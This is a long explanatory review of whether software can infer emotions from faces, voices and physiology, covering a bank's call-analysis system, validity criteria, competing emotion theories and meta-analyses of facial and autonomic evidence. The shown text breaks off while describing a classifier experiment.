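# Whether machines can infer emotions, and what telling people about it can achieve

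## What emotion-inferring systems measure and what would make them valid

Emotion inference means assigning an emotional state to a person from measured signals, such as facial movements, the sound of the voice or heart rate. Companies sell software that does this, under names such as emotion recognition and emotion AI, for call centres, hiring and fraud detection. *What's Real?* (Barrett and Theriault, 2025) describes a multibillion-dollar industry. The software usually outputs a label such as "angry" or "stressed". Psychologists have argued for about a century over whether such labels are true of the person. Regulators and companies increasingly tell people that the software is running, and how useful that information is depends partly on how often the labels are wrong.

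### From a phone call to a ranked list

Budapest Bank ran such software on its customer-service calls until 2021. Hungary's data protection authority investigated the bank and fined it in February 2022. The European Data Protection Board republished the authority's summary as *Data protection issues arising in connection with the use of Artificial Intelligence* (2022), which describes a working system unusually clearly.

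The bank recorded every customer-service phone call, and each night the software processed the new recordings. It first turned each recording into features, numbers that describe the signal. In *Budapest Bank stung with fine for carrying out emotional AI analysis incorrectly* (2022), the law firm Lewis Silkin lists periods of silence, people talking over each other, key words, speed, volume and tone.

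A model then maps features to an emotion. Developers usually train it on recordings already labeled with emotions (the ground truth) and adjust it until its outputs match those labels as closely as possible. Much depends on where the labels come from. *Unrequited Emotions* (2026), a survey of speech research, lists studies that give call screening as a motive but use EMO-DB, a set of recordings by German actors.

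At the bank, the system ranked customers by how likely they were to be dissatisfied or angry, and employees used the list to mark whom customer service should call back. The bank also used the results to rate its call handlers, according to CMS's *Hungary data authority issues heavy fine*, a note by another law firm. A single score for a voice therefore informed decisions about both the customer and the employee. Unlike a yes-or-no label, a ranked list always puts somebody at the top, even on a day when nobody was angry.

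Newer systems differ mostly in the middle of this chain. *Does the Voice Matter?* (2026), a study of frustration in patients' calls to an automated voice agent, uses speech encoders such as WavLM, a neural network that learns its own numerical description of speech from unlabelled recordings. Unlike "volume" or "speed", these features have no everyday names, which makes it harder to find out what in the voice led to a label. Other systems use only the transcript. The decision can also come much sooner. *Turning talk into actionable data* (2026), a press release from the South African technology company iOCO, advertises a small display that shows agents the client's emotions while the client is still speaking.

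### Felt, displayed and perceived emotion

The word "angry" on the bank's list could refer to three things. Felt emotion is what the caller feels, which researchers can usually learn only by asking. Displayed expression is what the caller's voice or face does, which instruments can measure. Perceived emotion is what a listener thinks the caller feels.

A worried customer who has lost her bank card might call on a bad line and speak loudly and fast so that the clerk can hear her. The clerk would think she was angry, and a model that relies on volume and speed would also classify her as angry. Another caller might be furious about a fee and have decided to close his account, but speak politely in short, level sentences, so that neither the clerk nor the model would detect his anger. Inferring emotion from speech can therefore fail because the way someone speaks is misinterpreted or because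 the feeling doesn't show in their speech.

Perception can also change while the display stays the same. Barrett's *Context Reconsidered* includes a photograph of a woman's face that looks very different once the reader learns that it shows Serena Williams, triumphant after beating her sister Venus at the 2008 US Open.

These distinctions determine what a system can learn. If listeners supplied the training labels, a perfect model would reproduce what listeners hear, including their mistakes. That may be enough for a bank that only wants to find calls that sound unpleasant, but it isn't enough to support a claim that a particular customer was angry. Speakers' own reports and outside annotators' labels can diverge, and *A Customer Journey in the Land of Oz* (2025), a study of customer-service dialogues, lists this problem among the gaps in the field.

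### Action units, categories and scales

The Facial Action Coding System (FACS), which Paul Ekman and Wallace Friesen published in 1978, is a standard way for researchers to record facial movement without interpreting what it means. It breaks visible movement into numbered action units, each corresponding to the contraction of a muscle or group of muscles. Action unit 4 lowers the brows, 6 raises the cheeks, and 12 pulls up the corners of the lips; 6 and 12 together make the so-called Duchenne smile. Human coders train for many weeks to mark which units are present and how strongly, and software can now code some of them automatically.

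The meaning comes from a further rule, for instance that units 4, 5, 7 and 23 together (lowered brows, raised upper lids, tightened lids and tightened lips) express anger. Researchers do not fully agree on these rules. *Emotional Expressions Reconsidered* (Barrett, Adolphs and colleagues, 2019), a long review of the evidence on faces, compares five published descriptions of the angry face, and the only unit common to all five is the lowered brow. Barrett and Theriault object to developers building a detector for scowls and calling the result "detecting anger". A system can be excellent at coding the muscles and still be poor at interpreting them.

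Most systems report emotion in one of two formats. The first is a set of categories, often anger, disgust, fear, happiness, sadness and surprise, plus "neutral". The software typically scores each category and reports the one with the highest score. If boredom and embarrassment aren't on the list, a bored or embarrassed caller still gets one of the listed labels.

The alternative is to use two scales: valence, from unpleasant to pleasant, and arousal, from calm to activated. The psychologist James Russell arranged emotion words on these two axes in his circumplex model, which *The Role of Affect Spin* contrasts with the idea of separate basic emotions. The scales avoid forcing a choice between words, but they can fail to separate different emotions. Anger and fear are both unpleasant and activated, so a customer who is furious with the bank and one who is terrified of losing her savings can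 get nearly the same scores, though the bank would want to treat them very differently.

### The four tests

Every one of these outputs rests on what Barrett and colleagues call a reverse inference. The software observes a signal and concludes something about the state behind it. What it needs is the probability of the emotion given the signal, p(angry | loud voice). Experiments often measure the opposite, p(loud voice | angry), and the two can be far apart:

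p(angry | loud) = p(loud | angry) × p(angry) / p(loud)

The share of callers flagged as angry who are in fact angry depends on how common anger is. Suppose, in an invented example, that 60 percent of angry callers raise their voices and 10 percent of other callers do. If 50 of 1,000 callers are angry, a system that flags every loud voice flags 30 angry callers and 95 others, so 24 percent of the flagged callers are angry. On a complaints line where 500 of 1,000 callers are angry, with the same rates of loudness, the system would flag 300 angry callers and 50 others, so about 86 percent of the flagged callers would be angry.

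Barrett and colleagues set four conditions for such an inference. Lisa Feldman Barrett has a stake in the theoretical dispute described below, but the conditions are standard in psychological measurement and don't depend on any theory of where emotions come from.

*Reliability* is how often the signal occurs when the emotion is present. If a man slams the door nearly every time he is angry with his family, door-slamming is a reliable sign of his anger. The review, adapting earlier work by Jonathan Haidt and Dacher Keltner, treats rates of 70 to 90 percent as strong support, 40 to 69 percent as moderate and 20 to 39 percent as weak. Doing better than chance is a much lower standard, so a link can be real but far too weak to support a useful judgment about one person on one occasion.

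*Specificity* is the degree to which the signal occurs only with that emotion, rather than with other emotions or none. People scowl when they are angry, but also when they thread a needle or read small print. Someone who scowls all day scowls whenever he is angry, so his scowl is perfectly reliable, but his colleagues can't use it to tell when he is angry.

*Generalisability* means that the link also holds for other people, cultures and situations. A grandmother may know that her grandson goes quiet when he is upset. If she applies this rule to his best friend, who is quiet by nature, she will worry for no reason. Similarly, a bank may use software on callers who differ in age, language or hearing from the people whose recordings were used to develop it.

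*Validity* is whether the person is really in the emotional state that the signal is supposed to show. Everyone in an office might agree that the manager is angry whenever she wears a certain expression, when she actually has a toothache. Their agreement cannot establish that she is angry, because they are all judging from the same face. *A Case for Moving Beyond Verbal Labeling in Facial Expression Perception Research* makes this point about the photographs used in much of the research. If a picture counts as an angry face because most people call it angry, it has only face validity, meaning that it looks right. The paper calls for evidence that expressions predict what a person does next, have different effects from non-emotional expressions, and go together with the person's bodily responses.

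Validity is the hardest of the four to establish, because it needs a measure of the emotion that does not depend on the signal under test. Researchers can ask people how they feel, but some people cannot put their emotions into words or do not notice them. Researchers can assume that a spider produces fear, but in some participants it produces curiosity. They can record heartbeat or brain activity, but someone still has to decide which pattern counts as fear. Barrett and colleagues conclude that every such measure involves some human inference. In practice, calling a system valid means that it agrees with the best available criterion, most often a person's own report.

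### Two theories of what the signals are

Basic emotion theory, associated mainly with Ekman, holds that evolution produced a small number of distinct emotions because each helped our ancestors deal with a recurring kind of threat or opportunity. *Basic emotions or constructed emotions* (van Heijst, Kret and Ploeger, 2025) explains that, on this view, each basic emotion has its own physiology, function and universal signal. Theorists in this tradition agree on at least five: happiness, sadness, fear, anger and disgust.

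The theory predicts that faces and bodies carry highly reliable and specific signals, each with a core that is recognisable everywhere, which is encouraging for machine inference. Its newer versions treat each expression as a cluster around a typical form and attribute larger departures to separate processes, such as social rules about what one may show, deliberate suppression or cultural "dialects". The theory can therefore explain the polite, furious customer as a man whose manners masked the signal. Its defenders generally don't claim that anger always looks the same; Barrett and colleagues quote two of them, Keltner and Daniel Cordaro, denying any "one-to-one correspondence" between muscle movements and experiences of emotion.

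According to Barrett's theory of constructed emotion, the brain keeps the body supplied and in balance by constantly interpreting sensations from inside and outside the body, using concepts learned from past experience and the surrounding culture. In this theory, an instance of anger is one such interpretation, so anger is a category of varied episodes with no distinctive facial expression or heart rate. *Facial Expressions of Emotion* (2019), the supplement to the 2019 review, predicts that any single configuration of the face should have low reliability and low specificity across people, situations and cultures.

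The variation should follow the context, including who else is present and what the person is trying to achieve, rather than being random. Someone might scowl to win an argument with a brother and smile when just as angry in front of an employer. On this account, both are full expressions of anger rather than disguises.

A developer's theory of emotion affects how they would try to fix a failing system. A follower of basic emotion theory would look for better sensors and ways to detect masking. A constructionist would want information about the situation and the person's history, and would expect a system that uses only faces to have limited accuracy however much data it gets.

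The theories are hard to tell apart because most experiments compare their results with chance. A link that is weak but better than chance is compatible with both, since basic emotion theorists can attribute the misses to masking and constructed emotion theorists can attribute them to context. Only a study that states in advance when the signal should and should not appear can separate them. The two camps also disagree about whether their theories conflict. Van Heijst and colleagues suggest that basic emotion theories explain emotion itself and that constructed emotion theory explains feeling, the conscious experience of emotion. Barrett, Atzil and colleagues (2025), in *The Theory of Constructed Emotion*, reply that this misrepresents their theory and that the two cannot be reconciled.

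### What each kind of study can test

Psychologists study emotional expression in two different ways, and confusing them causes many misunderstandings. In a production study, they try to induce an emotion, perhaps with a film clip, ask participants how they feel to check that it worked, and record what their faces do. This tests reliability directly. It also tests specificity if the researchers count how often the same face appears without the emotion. The result depends on whether the induction worked, since a clip meant to frighten people may only have bored them. Experiments on the heart, skin and voice use the same method and have the same weakness, even though measuring a pulse doesn't require a human judge.

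In a perception study, people look at faces or listen to voices and name the emotion. Repeating the study in several societies shows whether perceivers agree and whether their agreement generalises. Researchers learn about felt emotion only if they also know what the person being judged felt. Posed photographs provide no felt emotion to check the answers against, so *Faking It Isn’t Making It* argues that posed faces can show how people perceive expressions but not whether they perceive them accurately.

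Testing software against labelled data measures how closely its output matches the labels. Whether a high score shows that the system can read emotion depends on whether the labels record what people felt, what observers perceived or what actors were told to express. Studies in daily life and of systems in use can test whether laboratory results generalise to ordinary people on ordinary days, though it is usually harder to find out what people felt outside the laboratory.

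Research on notices examines what people understand, believe and do after being told about emotion inference, rather than whether the inference is accurate. An experiment can compare a bare notice, which states only that emotion inference is in use, with a validity disclosure, which also states what the developer tested the inference against, how often it is wrong, and for whom. Legal research can establish which of the two an organisation must provide.

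## Experiments that induce an emotion and record the face

Psychologists have been inducing emotions in laboratories and recording people's faces since at least 1924. These experiments come closest to testing whether a face reveals felt emotion, because the researchers have some evidence of the feeling besides the face itself.

### How the experiments work

*Coherence between Emotion and Facial Expression* (Reisenzein, Studtmann and Horstmann, 2013), a review of laboratory studies, describes a typical experiment from 1997. Participants watched a horror film, and disgust was the dominant emotion for 22 of them during one scene. Basic emotion theory predicts that disgusted people wrinkle the nose and raise the upper lip. Eight of the 22 (36 percent) wrinkled their noses, and none raised the upper lip.

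Other researchers have used cartoons, foul smells, tickling and staged events. In one study an accomplice cheated second-graders out of a prize. In another, people left the laboratory and unexpectedly found themselves in a strange new room. Participants usually rate their feelings against a list of emotion words.

Most teams film the face and have trained coders mark the action units. Some attach electrodes that pick up muscle contractions too small to see (electromyography). People tolerate only a few electrodes on the face, and most of the 123 electrode studies that Barrett and colleagues found measured one to six muscles.

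The simplest way to compare feelings with facial expressions is to count how many people made the predicted facial movement. Researchers can also correlate the strength of the feeling with the strength of the expression, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. They can calculate this correlation across people or within one person over a series of events, and the results may differ a lot. Someone with a lively face may smile more at a bad joke than a reserved friend does at a very good one. Comparing the two friends would hide that each smiles more at the better joke. Reisenzein and colleagues consider the within-person correlation the most informative measure.

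### How often the predicted face appears

For adults' spontaneous expressions, Barrett and colleagues relied mainly on a 2017 meta-analysis by Juan Durán, Rainer Reisenzein and José-Miguel Fernández-Dols, which statistically pooled results from 37 articles, most of them on laboratory experiments. For every emotion except fear, people made the predicted facial movements more often than chance. But the movements' reliability was weak on Barrett and colleagues' scale, and people usually did something else with their faces.

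The claim that people scowl in about a third of angry episodes comes from this research. *Professional actors demonstrate variability, not stereotypical expressions, when portraying emotional states* (Le Mau, Hoemann and colleagues, 2021) gives the rate as about 30 percent. Pocket's popular essay *Facial expressions do not reveal emotions* gives it as about 35 percent, including people who make only "some of the facial movements for a scowl". The 2017 averages combine experiments that looked for the whole angry face with experiments that looked for single action units from it, so a person who only lowered the brows could count. The averages for whole faces alone were lower.

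The rate also describes experiments rather than ordinary life, and each average in the meta-analysis is based on only 1 to 16 results. It describes a group, not any particular person. An experiment that angers each participant once cannot show whether three people in ten always scowl when angry or everyone scowls three times in ten. In the first case, a scowl detector would work well on some people and never on the rest.

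Two of the three researchers expanded the work in 2018 to 131 results from 76 studies with 4,487 participants. The predicted expression, whole or partial, appeared in 22 percent of cases on average, ranging from 11 to 35 percent by emotion. Durán and Fernández-Dols (2021), in *Do Emotions Result in their Predicted Facial Expressions?*, then separated whole expressions from partial ones. In studies that used the Facial Action Coding System and looked for the full expression, the average rate was 13 percent. Including partial expressions and other coding systems raised it to 23 percent. The intensity of the reported emotion and the intensity of the predicted expression had an average correlation of .30. The link was strongest for disgust and weakest for surprise. Results also varied considerably between samples, which suggests real differences between situations or groups of people that an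 average does not show.

The laboratory studies that Reisenzein and colleagues reviewed show how uneven the evidence is from one emotion to the next.

| Emotion | Predicted face | What people did |
|---|---|---|
| Amusement | Smile, with or without raised cheeks | 57 percent smiled at individual jokes, 23 percent with raised cheeks; 90 percent smiled or laughed at an unexpected funny event |
| Surprise | Raised brows, wide eyes, open mouth | At most 7.6 percent showed all three; in most experiments only a minority showed even one |
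| Disgust | Wrinkled nose, raised upper lip | 37 percent showed one or both during a film of a workshop accident |
| Fear | Raised and drawn-together brows, wide eyes, stretched mouth | Nobody showed the whole face during a frightening film; 18 percent showed at least one part |
| Anger | Lowered brows, tight lids, tight lips | 4 percent of the children whom the accomplice had cheated showed anger |
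| Sadness | Slanting brows, lowered lip corners | Correlations with the reported feeling ran from non-significant to .74 |

Amusement has the clearest link to facial expression. Across seven studies, the average within-person correlation between amusement and smiling was between .56 and .73, while for other pleasant feelings it was no higher than .36. One study found a correlation of .74 for sadness, but its film showed a crying woman, so some viewers may have copied her face. The evidence is thinnest for anger and fear, the emotions that security services and call centres care about most.

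Specificity is harder to assess because most of the studies do not report how often the predicted face appeared without the emotion, so neither the 2017 nor the 2018 analysis includes an average for it. The evidence on single movements is discouraging. The lowered brow, the only movement in all five angry-face descriptions mentioned above, was also the most frequent of the predicted movements in sadness and fear, and in one set of experiments it was the most frequent response to disgusting things. Reisenzein and colleagues suggest that people lower their brows when something is unpleasant, when it frustrates a goal or when they are making a mental effort. Barrett and colleagues make a similar point about the Duchenne smile, which people can produce on purpose when they aren't happy and which often signals friendliness or submission.

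The experiments also leave open how far their results generalise. In 2019 Barrett and colleagues could not find any study that had measured the faces of people in small, remote societies during emotional events. Claims about facial expressions in such societies rest on posed faces and on studies of how people judge faces.

### Professional actors

Le Mau and colleagues, including Barrett, used 604 photographs that Howard Schatz had taken of 155 actors for two books. Schatz had given the actors detailed scenes to play. In one, a biker comes out of a bar just as a man in a Porsche reverses into his motorcycle.

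In the first step, 839 people in the United States read the scenarios without seeing the faces and rated how strongly each one evoked each of 13 emotions. The researchers assigned every scenario to the emotion with the highest median rating, which gave them 128 anger scenarios. Three trained coders then marked the action units in the photographs. Finally the researchers scored how well each pose matched the face that basic emotion theory predicts:

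match = 2 × shared units / (units in the pose + units in the predicted face)

Suppose the predicted angry face consists of units 4, 5, 7 and 23, and an actor lowers the brows (4), tightens the lids (7) and smiles (12). The score is twice the number of shared units divided by the total number of units in the two faces, which here is 4/7, or .57. Because published descriptions of each expression differ, the researchers compared every pose with all the variants and took the median score. They treated .4 as the threshold for a moderate match.

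The average score across the 13 emotions was .32. Only happiness, fear, surprise and awe reached .4, and awe had just two scenarios. Actors scowled in about 30 percent of the anger scenarios, but about half of all scowls occurred in scenarios that evoked something else. Since anger scenarios made up 21 percent of the total, a scowl raised the chance that the scenario was an angry one from about one in five to one in two.

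The team then dropped the 13 categories and used a program to group the scenarios by their ratings, to see whether similar scenarios led to similar faces. In 34 of the resulting 80 groups, the faces were at least moderately alike. One of the 34 resembled the predicted fear face and another a mixture of fear and surprise; the rest resembled none of the standard expressions. Another group had smiles with raised cheeks and tightened lids, and its scenarios evoked happiness, interest, pride and surprise. The finding fits the idea that facial expressions depend on the situation, though most of the tightest groups contained only two to four photographs, too few to establish a new kind of expression.

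In several ways this was an easy test for the theory of fixed expressions. An actor posing for a photograph wants the viewer to understand the emotion, so has no reason to hide it, and does not depend on a film clip to feel it. Actors also exaggerate. *The impact of acting training on emotion recognition and expression*, a systematic review, describes a comparison in which actors' posed expressions of six emotions came out as more intense than those of non-actors. Some of the scenarios even contained words such as "angry" or "surprised". (Barrett told Northeastern Global News, in *You can’t determine emotion from someone’s facial movements*, that they contained no emotion words, but the published methods say that some did.)

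People tend to come closer to the predicted faces when they pose. When researchers asked students in several countries to show how they would express an emotion, the match for anger, fear and surprise was moderate to strong, well above the match when something actually angers or frightens people. Barrett and colleagues suspect that posers reproduce a shared stereotype. In *Facial Expressions of Basic Emotions in Japanese Laypeople*, however, participants given only a scenario clearly produced the expected face only for happiness and surprise, though they could imitate photographs of all the standard expressions.

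In one respect, the actors' task was a harder test for the theory, because the scenarios were complicated and good actors avoid clichés. The study also involved no felt emotion, so it can't show how a feeling moves the face. *Faking It Isn’t Making It* explains that two partly separate nerve systems control facial movement, one for spontaneous expressions and one for deliberate ones. Some patients with brain damage can smile on request but not in response to a pleasant event, and others have the opposite problem. The actors' photographs are therefore good evidence against the idea that everybody would communicate a given emotion with the same obvious face, but only indirect evidence about anger in a bank's customers.

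### Replies from defenders of universal expressions

Defenders of basic emotion theory, or universalists, have several explanations for these low numbers. One is that emotions induced in the laboratory are too weak. Researchers can't ethically terrify or enrage volunteers, and mild annoyance may not show on the face.

Some data support the idea that stronger emotions show on the face more often. In a study of people with a phobia of spiders, 33 percent of the highly distressed participants showed at least part of the fear expression when they approached a spider, compared with 6 percent of the mildly distressed. *Examining the relation between emotional experiences and emotional expressions*, a study of competitive tennis matches, found that the odds of a visible positive expression after a won point roughly doubled with each step up in the player's rating of the feeling. But two in three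 of the highly distressed participants in the spider study showed no part of the fear expression, and the tennis study distinguished only positive from negative emotion.

Other results count against weak induction as a general explanation. Studies that use electrodes, which detect movements too slight to see, usually find a looser link between face and feeling. Direct tests found that the link was stronger at higher intensity for amusement, but not for surprise or sadness. Winning a judo match is a strong induction, but only 8 of 55 winners in one field study and 25 of 119 in another produced a Duchenne smile. When Le Mau and colleagues repeated their analysis with the 444 most intense scenarios, the average match was .30 instead of .32.

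A second explanation is that participants who know a scientist is watching may suppress their expressions to follow social rules about what one may show. If so, people should be more expressive when they are alone, and researchers have tested this repeatedly. Company made no difference to expressions of surprise and usually increased smiling at jokes, especially if the companion was a friend. For disgust and sadness, company increased expression in some studies and reduced it in others. Even when participants were alone, their expressions were generally poor guides to what they felt, except for amusement. *Spontaneous Facial Actions Map onto Emotional Experiences in a Non-social Context* reports a similar result. Its 29 participants watched emotional films in a non-social setting, and their reported feelings predicted only 3 of the 20 action units that the coders could observe. With so few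 participants, the study could easily have missed weaker links.

Babies offer another check, because they cannot yet hide their feelings on purpose. Barrett and colleagues found no support for reliable or specific expressions in newborns, infants and toddlers, but they also describe how hard such studies are to interpret. In a 1983 experiment, seven-month-olds scowled when someone took a cookie away, and the researchers described this as anger. Members of the same group later concluded that such movements accompany distress in general. Because an adult has to decide what the baby feels, infant studies can't refute the suppression argument on their own.

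A universalist could still say that adults suppress expressions out of habit, even in an empty room. *Faking It Isn't Making It* makes the related claim that voluntary control shapes most expressions and that pure readouts of emotion are rare. This would defend the theory but undermine its applications, because a camera records the face left after suppression.

Mixed emotions better explain some of the misses. *The Role of Co-occurring Emotions and Personality Traits in Anger Expression* cites research showing that people often feel anger together with sadness, fear, disgust or surprise. A film meant to cause anger may therefore cause a blend, and a coder looking for pure anger would record a failure. The actors' data fit this to some extent. The intense scenarios evoked a wider range of emotions than the others, and in them the average share of predicted faces that appeared with the wrong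 emotion rose from 58 to 77 percent. But a blend should leave parts of each predicted face visible, and on average the predicted face appears only 23 percent of the time even when partial expressions count. Customers and job applicants have mixed feelings too, so software would face the same difficulty.

Another complaint is that the coding is too strict. Requiring every predicted movement at once is a severe test, as the gap between 13 and 23 percent shows. But if a lowered brow is enough to count as anger, more angry people will pass the test, and so will people who are sad, frightened or concentrating. Le Mau and colleagues' scoring was already lenient, since an actor who only lowered the brows would score exactly .4 against the formula 4, 5, 7 and 23.

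The most serious challenge to Durán and Fernández-Dols is a published comment, *Emotions do reliably co-occur with predicted facial signals* (2023), which accepts their averages but draws the opposite conclusion. It notes that the association is up to 1.5 times the average effect in social psychology and larger than 76 percent of the pooled effects in social and personality psychology. It also objects that the main analyses lowered the result by excluding within-person designs and leaving amusement out of the happiness category.

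The objection about exclusions is fair, since amusement has by far the strongest link between feeling and expression, and Reisenzein and colleagues trust within-person designs most. Including them would raise the average, mainly because of amusement, but would not change the results for anger and fear. A user of emotion inference needs to know how well an expression indicates a feeling, and comparing the correlation with other effects in psychology doesn't show that. A correlation of .30 is good evidence that feeling and face are connected. But if both are normally distributed, a person whose feeling is stronger than the median has about a 60 percent chance of an expression stronger than the median, compared with 50 percent if the two were unrelated. At .70, roughly the level for amusement, the chance is about 75 percent.

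Some universalists have revised their claim. In Emotion Researcher's *Debate*, Keltner and Cordaro accept that some emotions have no distinct facial expression and argue that people also signal emotion through the voice, gaze, touch and movements of the head and body. If they are right, as they may well be, a system that sees only the face misses much of the signal.

### What a weak link can support

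*Faking It Isn't Making It* (July 2025) cites both sides of the meta-analysis dispute and describes the link between emotion and facial expression as above chance but weak and variable. Such a link is still useful for comparing groups. A studio could show each of two cuts of a comedy to several hundred people and count the smiles, since the differences between individual viewers would largely cancel out. The link between amusement and smiling is the best supported in this literature, and the studio would not need to know whether any particular viewer was amused. A weak signal can also add something to a judgment that already draws on the situation and knowledge of the person.

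Labelling one person's emotion on one occasion is harder. Suppose that people in a waiting room scowled as often as Le Mau and colleagues' actors, who did so in about 30 percent of anger scenarios and, by the same figures, in about 8 percent of the others. If 50 of 1,000 people were angry, 15 angry people and 76 others would scowl, so only 16 percent of the scowling people would be angry.

The faces without a scowl would be almost as uninformative. Thirty-five of the 50 angry people would not be scowling, and not seeing a scowl would lower the chance that somebody was angry only from 5 percent to about 4 percent.

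## Experiments on the heart, skin and voice

Heart and skin recordings seem like a way to detect the feelings of a customer who stays polite, because few people can stop their palms sweating on purpose. Researchers have studied the physiology of emotion for about a century, with experiments much like those on the face. Two large reviews of this work reached opposite conclusions. Kreibig (2010), in *Autonomic nervous system activity in emotion*, found that bodily patterns differed considerably between emotions. Siegel, Sands and colleagues (2018), in *Emotion Fingerprints or Emotion Populations?*, found no bodily change that was specific to any emotion.

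### What the instruments record

The autonomic nervous system regulates the heart, lungs, blood vessels and sweat glands largely without deliberate control. Its sympathetic branch generally mobilises energy, and its parasympathetic branch generally helps restore it.

Heart rate is the number of beats per minute. The sympathetic and parasympathetic branches of the nervous system both act on the heart, so a pulse can quicken because the first speeds it up or because the second stops slowing it. Heart-rate variability is the variation in the time between beats. The heart normally speeds up a little on each breath in and slows on each breath out, and emotion researchers mostly use this part of the variation, which they treat as a measure of parasympathetic influence.

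Skin conductance, a measure of how well the skin conducts electricity, rises with sweating. Researchers report its general level, which drifts slowly, or count the short peaks called skin conductance responses. A belt around the chest records how fast and how deeply a person breathes.

All of these readings change for many reasons. A woman whose pulse has risen by 15 beats a minute may be frightened, or she may have just climbed the stairs or be doing sums in her head. Coffee can raise blood pressure and skin conductance, and so can a tense meeting. Kreibig uses a model by the psychologist Gerhard Stemmler that separates three influences on the body, though an instrument records only their sum. The first is the situation apart from the emotion, including posture, room temperature, movement and mental effort. The second is whatever the emotion requires the person to do at that moment, such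 as running away or keeping still. The third is the emotion itself, and only this part could contain a signature that stays the same from one occasion to the next.

Laboratory researchers can hold the situation fairly constant by seating everyone in the same room and recording a calm baseline first, which a shop or an employer usually can't do.

Feelings can also change without any visible effect on the body. Kreibig cites experiments in which films, music, memories or smells changed people's moods over eight to ten minutes, while their blood pressure, heart rate and skin conductance stayed at baseline.

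### The case for distinct patterns

Kreibig collected 134 publications that reported experiments on healthy people and sorted the emotions into 16 groups, using a dictionary to decide which labels were synonyms. For each emotion and each bodily measure, the review gives the direction of change that most studies found, as long as at least three studies agreed. It counted every study equally, regardless of the number of participants.

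Anger and fear are the most useful pair for testing the theories because both are unpleasant and involve high arousal. In both, people's hearts usually beat faster, their breathing quickened and their skin conductance rose. They differed in total peripheral resistance, the overall resistance of the blood vessels to blood flow, which rose in anger as the vessels narrowed, but fell in fear. Fear was the only emotion in the review for which this resistance fell.

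Some everyday emotion labels covered more than one bodily pattern. Hearts sped up when people were disgusted by contamination and slowed when they were disgusted by mutilation. Sad people had faster hearts if they cried and slower ones if they did not. Sad film scenes about a loss still to come, such as a husband waiting for the result of his wife's operation, mostly activated the body. Scenes about a loss that had already happened, such as the death of Bambi's mother, mostly had the opposite effect.

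The pleasant emotions also differed. Heart-rate variability rose in amusement and joy but fell in happiness, by which Kreibig means a feeling of well-being, often after some good fortune. This evidence is weaker, because only a few studies had looked at pride, and studies of amusement had conflicting results on whether the heart slows, speeds up or does neither.

Even the contrast between anger and fear has exceptions. In studies of people who directed their anger at themselves, peripheral resistance fell, as it does in fear. Pictures of angry faces slowed the heart, perhaps because an angry face frightens people more than it angers them.

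### The case against them

Siegel and colleagues searched for experiments published from 1950 to 2013 and included about 200 studies of 8,443 adults. (The supplement *Facial Expressions of Emotion* lists more than 20,000 participants for the meta-analysis, but many people contributed to several results.) The team expressed each of 739 results from these studies as a standardised change from the person's resting baseline, where 0.5 means a rise of half a standard deviation, and gave larger studies more weight.

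They also included neutral conditions, such as a film meant to evoke no particular emotion. Without these, a reader could mistake the effect of sitting through any film for the effect of sadness. The table gives Siegel and colleagues' average changes for five common measures. "Unclear" marks an average that they could not distinguish from zero, and a dash means fewer than four results.

| Measure | Anger | Disgust | Fear | Happiness | Sadness | Neutral |
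|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart rate | 0.52 | 0.07 (unclear) | 0.49 | 0.33 | 0.36 | 0.21 (unclear) |
| Heart-rate variability | −0.18 (unclear) | 0.09 (unclear) | 0.45 (unclear) | 0.19 (unclear) | −0.02 (unclear) | −0.09 (unclear) |
| Breathing rate | 1.47 | – | 0.91 | 0.47 | 0.41 | −0.09 (unclear) |
| Skin conductance responses | 0.45 | 0.48 | 0.61 | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.15 (unclear) |
| Systolic blood pressure | 0.66 | – | 0.57 | 0.37 (unclear) | 0.45 | 0.32 |

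Skin conductance responses increased by about the same amount in all five emotions and hardly at all in the neutral condition. So on average they distinguish an emotional episode from an unemotional one, but not anger from happiness. Systolic blood pressure, the peak pressure during each heartbeat, rose even in the neutral condition. The largest number in the table, for breathing in anger, comes from only five results with 109 participants, and those results varied greatly.

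The variation between results matters as much as the averages. Siegel and colleagues had at least four results for each of 35 combinations of an emotion and a bodily measure, and the average change was statistically significant in 22. In 16 of the 35, a moderate to substantial part of the variation came from real differences between results rather than chance. The kind of participant explained some of it. In fear experiments, heart and breathing rates barely changed among students but rose markedly among other members of the community. The method of inducing the emotion, such as film or imagination, explained very little.

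Journals also tend to publish positive results, which inflates averages. When the team modelled a severe version of this bias, the average change fell by 53 percent for sadness, 44 percent for happiness and 31 percent for anger.

Siegel and colleagues warn against assuming that an average describes any individual case. No family has 3.13 members, for example, though that was the average size of a middle-class American family in 2014.

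### Why the reviews disagree

Part of the disagreement comes from how Kreibig and Siegel and colleagues combine results. Suppose that seven of ten experiments find a slight rise in heart rate and three find a fall. Kreibig's method gives a rise, while Siegel and colleagues' method gives a small average change with a lot of scatter. Both descriptions are correct, but inferring an emotion from one person's pulse requires knowing the size and the scatter.

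The reviews also divide up emotions differently. Siegel and colleagues put every disgust experiment into one category, so if contamination speeds the heart and mutilation slows it, the two effects could cancel out. Their average for heart rate in disgust, 0.07, fits this explanation. But a mixture of rises and falls should also make the individual results vary widely, and these 12 results varied no more than chance would predict, although 12 are too few to rule out a modest difference between the two kinds of disgust.

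The meta-analysis could not test Kreibig's claim about total peripheral resistance, the best candidate for telling anger from fear, because it had eight results for anger and only one for fear. A 2004 meta-analysis by Stemmler compared the two emotions directly. Kreibig cites it as evidence of "considerable specificity", while Siegel and colleagues cite it as evidence of some consistency amid substantial variation.

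Barrett and Karen Quigley are both senior authors of the meta-analysis. They had already concluded that the evidence for consistent and specific bodily responses was minimal, in Quigley and Barrett (2014), *Is there consistency and specificity of autonomic changes during emotional episodes?* The meta-analysis is therefore not an independent confirmation of their earlier conclusion. But the numbers in the table don't depend on their theory, and a believer in basic emotions would have to explain why skin conductance responses are so alike.

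Defenders of distinct patterns can reply, as they do about faces, that laboratory emotions are too weak. They also argue that researchers should combine many measures, since two emotions might share a fast pulse but differ in their overall pattern. Kreibig criticises studies that relied only on "convenience measures" such as heart rate and skin conductance, as 23 of the 134 publications did.

Even if Kreibig is right, the patterns would be hard to use outside a laboratory. Calculating peripheral resistance requires both blood pressure and the amount of blood the heart pumps, but a typical wristband measures only the pulse and perhaps the skin. Interpreting the measurements would also depend on which kind of sadness or disgust was involved, so the system would first need information about the situation.

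### Why a program can succeed in one laboratory and fail on new people

Siegel and colleagues tested the argument about overall patterns by training a classifier, a program that learns to assign cases to categories. Each of the 241 cases was a set of average changes for one emotion in an experiment. The team repeatedly trained the program on nine tenths of the cases and tested it on the rest, where it had to choose among the five emotions and neutral.

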